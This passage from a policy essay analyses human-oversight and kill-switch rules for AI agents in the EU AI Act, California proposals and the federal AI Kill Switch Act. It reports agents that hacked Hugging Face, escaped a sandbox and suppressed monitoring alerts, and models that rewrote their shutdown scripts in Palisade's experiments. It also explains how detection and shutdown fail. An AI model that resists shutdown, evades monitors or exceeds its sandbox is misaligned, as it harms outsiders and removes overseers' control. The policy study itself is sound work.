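General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If the provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The high-risk rules could therefore cover more agents than the list of eight areas suggests, but they might not apply to an agent consistently sold for programming. A customer who turns a general tool into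 an agent for sifting job applications may take on the provider's duties, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report.

The guidelines aren't binding, and on 12 November 2026 Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending law fixed these dates whether or not the technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies revise frontier agents often, so many may not keep this exemption for long. For systems meant for public authorities, the draft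 guidelines give a final deadline of August 2030, so a welfare office that bought its agent early could have more than two extra years to comply.

Separate rules already apply to the models inside agents. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said in April 2026 that the AI Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). Developers of the most capable models must assess and manage serious risks, including those from autonomy and tool use, but these rules don't require anyone to approve an agent's actions. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

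The voluntary code that helps companies follow these rules does use the word "oversight", but for overseeing risk within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works. The developer must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is closer to Green's institutional oversight than to a person clicking "approve", although he also wanted the public or an elected body to have a say. It also suits agents better, because a committee can decide how much monitoring a test needs without reading every command. But a company, like a welfare office, could fill all four roles on paper without doing the work they require.

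### When a human decision counts as automated

European data protection law can treat an algorithm's output as an automated decision even if a human nominally reviews it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her a general outline but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that if only the lender's decision counted, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA,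 and the lender wouldn't have one to give.

If a landlord nearly always follows an agent's recommendation to reject a tenant, the same reasoning could make the recommendation an automated decision, even if the landlord signs the rejection. The tenant could then usually demand that a person review her case. It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to a caseworker checking her own office's agent, because the judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. Article 22 also doesn't cover most of what coding agents do, since it applies only to decisions that affect a person legally or in a similarly serious way.

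The test also has the same weakness as the override rate. A court will probably find that a lender "draws strongly" on a score if the lender rarely departs from it. By that measure, Ana, the perfect imaginary reviewer, would seem to review in name only, just like the useless Boris. The judgment can help expose a rubber stamp, but a good reviewer of a mostly reliable agent would need evidence of her catch rate to show that she isn't one.

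American states are also writing human review into their rules. Spatola names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states whose frameworks for government AI include stronger safeguards of this kind. California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027, define human involvement as review by someone who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that provides such a reviewer is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, whereas the Commission's draft doesn't let a company avoid regulation by adding a reviewer.

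The other rule covers health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not software, may refuse treatment in California as not medically necessary. The rule specifies who is competent to decide more precisely than Article 26 does. But an insurer could still give its physicians hundreds of refusals a day to sign. Neither rule requires organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors.

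### Who took the blame in 2026

Elish predicts that the person nearest the machine will tend to be blamed, but after the Hugging Face attack the company was. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed "Does". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that "Does" is a legal term for parties the state may add later. Bonta wants a court order and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves. He blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, not the on-call staff who advised in June that the run could continue.

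OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also sent companies its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that some of these covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, and that the Commission hasn't officially named the recipients. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

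This is weak evidence against the crumple-zone prediction, because nobody had approved the agents' steps. The choice of defendant is also weak evidence of whom the public blames. The AI Office questioned model developers because those rules bind them, and California wants secure test environments, which only a company can provide. The on-call staff are the closest to operators, and their treatment is evidence against the stronger claim that someone junior always gets blamed. But they are only one group, and their advice became public months later as a detail in a long report.

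A better test would be a case in which a developer clicked "approve" and the agent then wiped a customer's database. The log would show her name, the command and the time. Anthropic's experiment suggests that most people would have approved the command too, but her employer might see only the click. To test the prediction properly, researchers could collect such cases, match them with similar accidents in which an automated reviewer allowed the command, and compare whom the employer, the vendor and the press held responsible. Auto mode may protect users from blame because the vendor's software made the last decision, although the vendor could reply that the user had chosen the mode.

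Articles 14 and 26 could produce more cases of this kind, because a welfare office that follows the Act will have a list of named supervisors. The Act places the legal duties on the provider and the office, not the caseworker, but after a scandal the office can say that it gave a trained person the authority to refuse and that she didn't use it.

California's suit also bears on the reassurance claim. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight. If a court finds such statements misleading, it could penalise a company for promising supervision that it didn't provide. That would address false assurance without requiring anyone to add a reviewer, but only where a company has made a promise. A company that follows a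 weak legal requirement exactly may reassure the public just as much without saying anything false.

### Wording that somebody could test

Spatola proposes that agencies test whether their staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, monitor for over-reliance during use, and make sure the right to override works in practice. A law could turn this into a duty such as: *the deployer must measure what share of harmful actions its reviewers stop, using planted errors at normal workload, and must not give a reviewer more requests than those tests support.* The law should also require the deployer to report how many harmful actions get through, because a safer agent can do less harm even when its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors.

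Legislators may not need to amend the AI Act to define "effectively" overseen in numbers, because a technical standard still in development could do so. Companies that follow an official technical standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, after missing two deadlines.

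The welfare office could measure its caseworkers' catch rate with little extra work, since they already read proposals. It could slip two wrongful refusals into each day's 2,000 proposals, using fictitious applicants so that nobody loses a benefit. After ten weeks it would have 100 results. If the caseworkers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%.

A small organisation couldn't do this. If it reviewed 20 proposals a day and planted errors at the same rate, it would need about 20 years to collect 100 results. It could plant errors more often, but people notice frequent targets more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate how many errors its reviewers normally catch. Small deployers would have to rely on tests the provider ran with other people, who wouldn't know the deployer's cases. Scoring individual reviewers is also hard. If the pass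 mark were 16 out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who normally catches 80% would fail more than a third of the time.

Limits on requests would cost much more. If tests showed that caseworkers became careless after 60 proposals a day, the office would need 34 of them instead of ten, or it would have to slow the agent down. Either could wipe out the savings that justified the agent. This is a real objection to the law, but it also casts doubt on the office's claim that ten people were overseeing the agent. A better objection is that nobody knows the right limit, since it is still unclear how fast reviewers tire. A fixed limit in legislation would be a guess, which is why the wording above ties the limit to each deployer's own tests.

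Deployers could also cheat by planting errors that anyone would notice. An outside auditor could choose the errors instead, but auditors want to be hired again. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that they feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November 2026 an expert panel advising California's governor recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Regulators would struggle to do the testing themselves. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

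The duty should also specify who is responsible for a missed error. If the deployer exceeded its own limit or hid information a reviewer needed, the deployer should remain responsible. Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest a limit to this protection for staff. A caseworker who had the file, the time and the authority but didn't look would still be responsible, which addresses the objection some employers will raise that the rule makes staff careless.

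Measurement might show that a human reviewer adds very little to an automated one, as in Anthropic's experiment. A coding company that finds this should be free to spend the money for human review on better automated checks or tighter limits on what the agent can access. A welfare office has other reasons to keep caseworkers, since applicants may want a person to hear them explain why their income dropped. A law that keeps caseworkers for that purpose should give them time to talk to applicants, and shouldn't count their signatures as protection against the agent's mistakes.

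## What shutdown requirements can achieve with agents

A welfare office that can't afford enough caseworkers to read its agent's proposals can still afford somebody who can switch the agent off. Since the incidents of summer 2026, American lawmakers have concentrated on shutdown requirements, which they usually call "kill switches". These require a shutdown capability, the technical and organisational ability to stop a model or agent partly or completely, but they don't require anyone to judge the agent's actions one by one.

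Most of the evidence against human oversight is about constant attention, so it applies less to a duty to make one rare decision. If a company's agents work twice as fast, its reviewers have twice as much to read, but it still needs only one switch. The person in charge of the switch also needs less expertise than a reviewer. She can tell that an agent in a sealed environment shouldn't be sending data to the internet, even if she could never have written its code. And if the work can easily resume, she can stop it on suspicion without losing much.

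However, rarity can also make decisions difficult. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, someone who has never had to stop an agent must recognise, without practice, when to do so. For instance, few of the physicians advised by a failing AI system realised that it had broken down.

### Four steps from alarm to standstill

To stop an agent, someone has to notice a problem, someone has to decide to act, people or software have to carry out the order, and the system and its effects have to stop. A kill switch helps with carrying out the order, but a company with an excellent one can still fail at the other steps.

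At AISI, for example, the alarm took about three days and the shutdown an hour, so an instant off switch would have shortened the episode by less than 2%. A law that requires a switch but no monitoring can therefore reassure people without speeding up detection, the slowest step.

People can also make the wrong decision about a shutdown when they know the facts. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff identified what the agents were doing but saw no need to stop the run, so a better switch would have made no difference. An outsider who spots a problem has even less influence. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such switches, warns that a developer who notices danger in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them.

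The cost of a shutdown makes it harder to decide whether to act on an alarm. Suppose, hypothetically, that an alarm about a popular model has a 2% chance of being real, and taking the model offline for a day costs its developer $50 million. A shutdown is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping. Here *H* would have to exceed $2.5 billion. If the developer could instead suspend the one account that caused the alarm, at a cost of $5,000, the threshold would fall to $250,000. A company that counts only its own losses will wait longer, because much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

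Stopping an agent does more harm as customers come to depend on it. When the welfare office's agent stops, 2,000 applications a day go undecided. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to rely on the same few models. They recommend fallback plans and alternative models. These would protect customers and make developers more willing to use the switch.

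Fear of blame, like money, may discourage managers from stopping runs. A manager who stops a harmless run has visibly wasted everyone's time, while one who lets a suspicious run continue usually faces no consequences. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts could help because the manager can say she followed it.

Many organisations don't know whether they could carry out an order to shut down an agent. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting alarming figures. Some of these organisations may have a switch that works, but they can't rely on it until they have tested it.

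Products for shutting down agents already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says an order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which an independent tester could check.

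Stopping an agent may not stop its effects. The credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face remained usable until Hugging Face replaced them, whether or not the agents were running. An abrupt stop can also do damage, for instance if an agent has deleted a customer database but not yet written its replacement. This is a good reason for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to require a *safe* halt.

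Copies of a model are even harder to shut down, because anyone with enough computers and the model's weights, the large set of numbers that make it up, can run it. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that disconnecting users from a data centre works well for models that run there, as nearly all do. A developer's switch has no effect on a stolen copy, and switching off a model on a customer's own machine requires remote access and a switch that the customer may disable.

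Hardware controls could stop some of these copies. Axios cites a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with valid authorisation. But this would work only on chips built that way, and whoever issued the authorisations would have a great deal of power.

### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

An agent might also resist. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve simple maths problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models rewrote the shutdown script so they could carry on. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit instruction to do so.

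Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but none about which mattered more. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. This suggests the models had been trying to complete their task rather than preserve themselves.

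Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) then tested more models and more versions of the instructions. It found that behaviour depended heavily on how clearly and strongly the prompt told the model to allow the shutdown. But several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers normally put standing rules in the system prompt.

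The dispute matters for predicting what future models will do, but an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own shutdown switch, whatever its motive. Palisade had deliberately given the model access to the script. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it without its cooperation, provided that the agent can't get at the controls. That condition isn't guaranteed, since agents at OpenAI obtained monitoring credentials and were able to suppress alerts. Neither is the same as blocking a shutdown, but a company that never receives an alert may not know that it needs to shut the agent down.

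### What companies have already stopped

A government can force a large-scale shutdown without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify the nationality of so many users, so in effect the models went offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein. According to Mondaq's article, the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and British customers lost access without warning.

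This is the best evidence that a developer can switch off a commercial model when told to. It also shows that such an order can be clumsy, since this one concerned foreigners but American customers lost the service too. The government relied on export controls, and Rozenshtein objects that no coherent legal framework determines when it may use such power or by what standard.

Developers have also stopped work voluntarily. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside hacking evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, covering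 most training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

So these companies can stop expensive work and are sometimes willing to. But a planned pause is a much easier test than an emergency. OpenAI announced the first pause five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and its managers chose what to stop. Pausing also gives companies time but doesn't fix anything by itself. Just over three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, another of its agents escaped from a sandbox.

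### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring certain companies to be able to:

- stop a model from running;
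- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the model down altogether.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency describes some of these as requirements for companies, but the bill itself doesn't require them. It should go further, because when an alarm is uncertain, a partial stop that causes little disruption is much more likely to be worthwhile than a full shutdown.

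A company is covered if it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate system, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its launch, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The department could avoid this by treating a company's models as one system, or by changing the definitions, which it must update every year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

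The government could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident". This means that one of the following has happened outside of testing:

- somebody or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
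- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

The last of these requires no minimum amount of harm. An agent that turned off a safety check to finish a programming task would arguably qualify. If companies reported every such case, officials would have the same problem as the reviewer with 50 false flags an hour.

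Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is reasonable for an investigation but far too slow for an emergency that unfolds in hours. Legislators may have expected companies to stop the system themselves and report later, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for stopping it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can order action in proportion to the danger after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and records, notifies users where possible and confirms that it has complied. The government then verifies this by audit, inspection or other means. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider and can also go to a federal appeals court, but its request to the Secretary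 does not suspend the order.

Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so paying the maximum fine would cost it less than switching the model off. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would be a more serious threat to a company of that size.

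The bill's biggest weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. The department could require tests in its rules. But the bill also excuses a "technical defect" that causes a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. So a company that found its switch didn't work might have a month to repair it without breaking the law.

The bill also contains no provisions on monitoring. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues for the bill by pointing out that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. That is an argument for earlier detection, which a shutdown switch doesn't help with.

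The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

Other federal bills overlap with it. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling agents, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in September, ITPro reports. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. This could block part of California's plans, although one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

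### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The draft of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Anadolu Agency calls the disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst, and it may have hastened the bill's introduction. But the drafters can hardly have had this breach in mind, and the bill fits the case badly.

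The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of the hacking test the agents were taking. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. The government's argument seems stronger, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a set of exercises with a scoring program is structured. Anadolu Agency doubts that the breach would have triggered the law, and Broadband Breakfast treats the question as open.

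The bill also covers only technology that companies offer to others. According to Anadolu Agency, the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model still in internal testing. The bill would not cover the more advanced model until OpenAI offered it to customers, although a model can evidently attack outsiders while it is still being tested.

Even if the bill had covered the breach, it would probably have made little difference. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. The government could still have ordered restrictions to prevent another attack.

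Legislators could close both gaps by treating any test that affects someone who hadn't agreed to it as an incident, and by requiring a shutdown capability from the start of training. A California bill had proposed the second change two years earlier.

### California's second attempt

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". As the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) explains, this applied to models they directly controlled, so it would not have made them responsible for copies elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, worried that it would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could also be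 dangerous.

On 18 September 2026 he revived the idea. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several possible changes to the law. One was a kill switch for frontier models, and an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. The order did not require any company to build one.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers show they can shut down their models and that the state have the power to order an emergency shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the legislature would have to approve these recommendations, and California currently has no such shutdown power. State legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real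 shutdown authority" into law.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives the fullest description of the shutdown plans. Developers would prepare them with the companies that provide their computing power, whose involvement could be valuable if a developer lost control of its own systems. The plans would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that models can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The developer would be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases, when the developer couldn't or wouldn't act.

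| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Models not yet released | Apparently not covered | Plans include stopping training |
| Tests of the switch | None required in the bill | Regular independent tests |
| When the government may order a shutdown | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
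| If the company challenges the order | Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend it | It stays in force unless a court suspends it |
| Status in late November 2026 | In committee | Recommendations only |

California's version improves on the weakest parts of the federal bill because somebody would test the switch and officials could act before an incident. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and end the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened.

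But officials can't have "compelling evidence" of a danger that the developer hasn't noticed. If the 48 hours start when the developer learns of an incident, as the federal bill's 15 days do, the deadline would not have helped with the breaches that Anthropic overlooked from April to July. Continuous outside assessment, which the report also recommends, might catch some of these cases, depending on what the assessors can see. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

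### A false baseline of safety

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raises an economic liberal's objection to shutdown requirements that resembles Green's. He argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandated switch would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". While Green worries that officials and the public will relax, Thierer expects companies to meet the government's minimum and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

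A shutdown requirement would make things worse only if companies would do more without it than with it. The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit that very well. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to want safe tests, yet both overlooked serious misbehaviour by their own agents. Thierer draws a comparison with American drone rules, which he thinks held back an industry unjustifiably, but this example concerns lost innovation more than lost safety. His objection is much stronger against a requirement that a company can meet by having a switch nobody has tested.

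Guccione, who thinks a kill switch would help but not make AI secure by itself, says it would shift trust from vendors' claims to controls that customers can verify. That is true only if someone verifies them. Barlet expects clear safeguards to make organisations more willing to invest in AI. This is close to the adoption claim, except that Barlet sees wider use as a benefit. Wider use is a benefit if the switch works, but if it doesn't, customers will have given agents more work because of a false promise.

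Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough to help and fears that officials would abuse the power. Lieu answers such doubts by arguing that AI systems now take actions and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous ones. Moran says humans must keep the ability to control the technology they build. The June 2026 order gives Lieu's argument some force because it shows that the government can already shut down a model under rules written for another purpose. Lieu's bill would at least require a stated trigger, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But it wouldn't remove the older power, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls.

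Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets switched off and when a shutdown is justified. The federal bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the decision-maker, but its loosest trigger could apply to a trivial programming error. It is even less clear what would be switched off. Lieu means a company's model, while MuleSoft's customers may mean one agent. Malo Bourgon, in testimony on openparliament.ca, uses "off-switch" more broadly to mean the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict AI development itself. Someone reassured by the term may therefore have in mind something other than what the law requires.

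A drill could at least show what a particular switch does. An outside tester would start a harmless imitation of a rogue agent without warning the staff, let it try to evade shutdown, and measure the time from its first forbidden act until everything it had started had stopped. Unlike a scheduled demonstration, which would test only the switch, this would test all four steps, including whether anyone noticed.

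The button itself needs many trials. A company whose button worked in all of 20 drills could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about one time in seven. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than one time in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row. Software can run that many trials of the button overnight, but staff who faced 300 surprise drills would soon start treating alarms as drills. A company would have to run the full exercise much less often, so it would have less evidence of how reliably its staff respond than of how reliably the button works.
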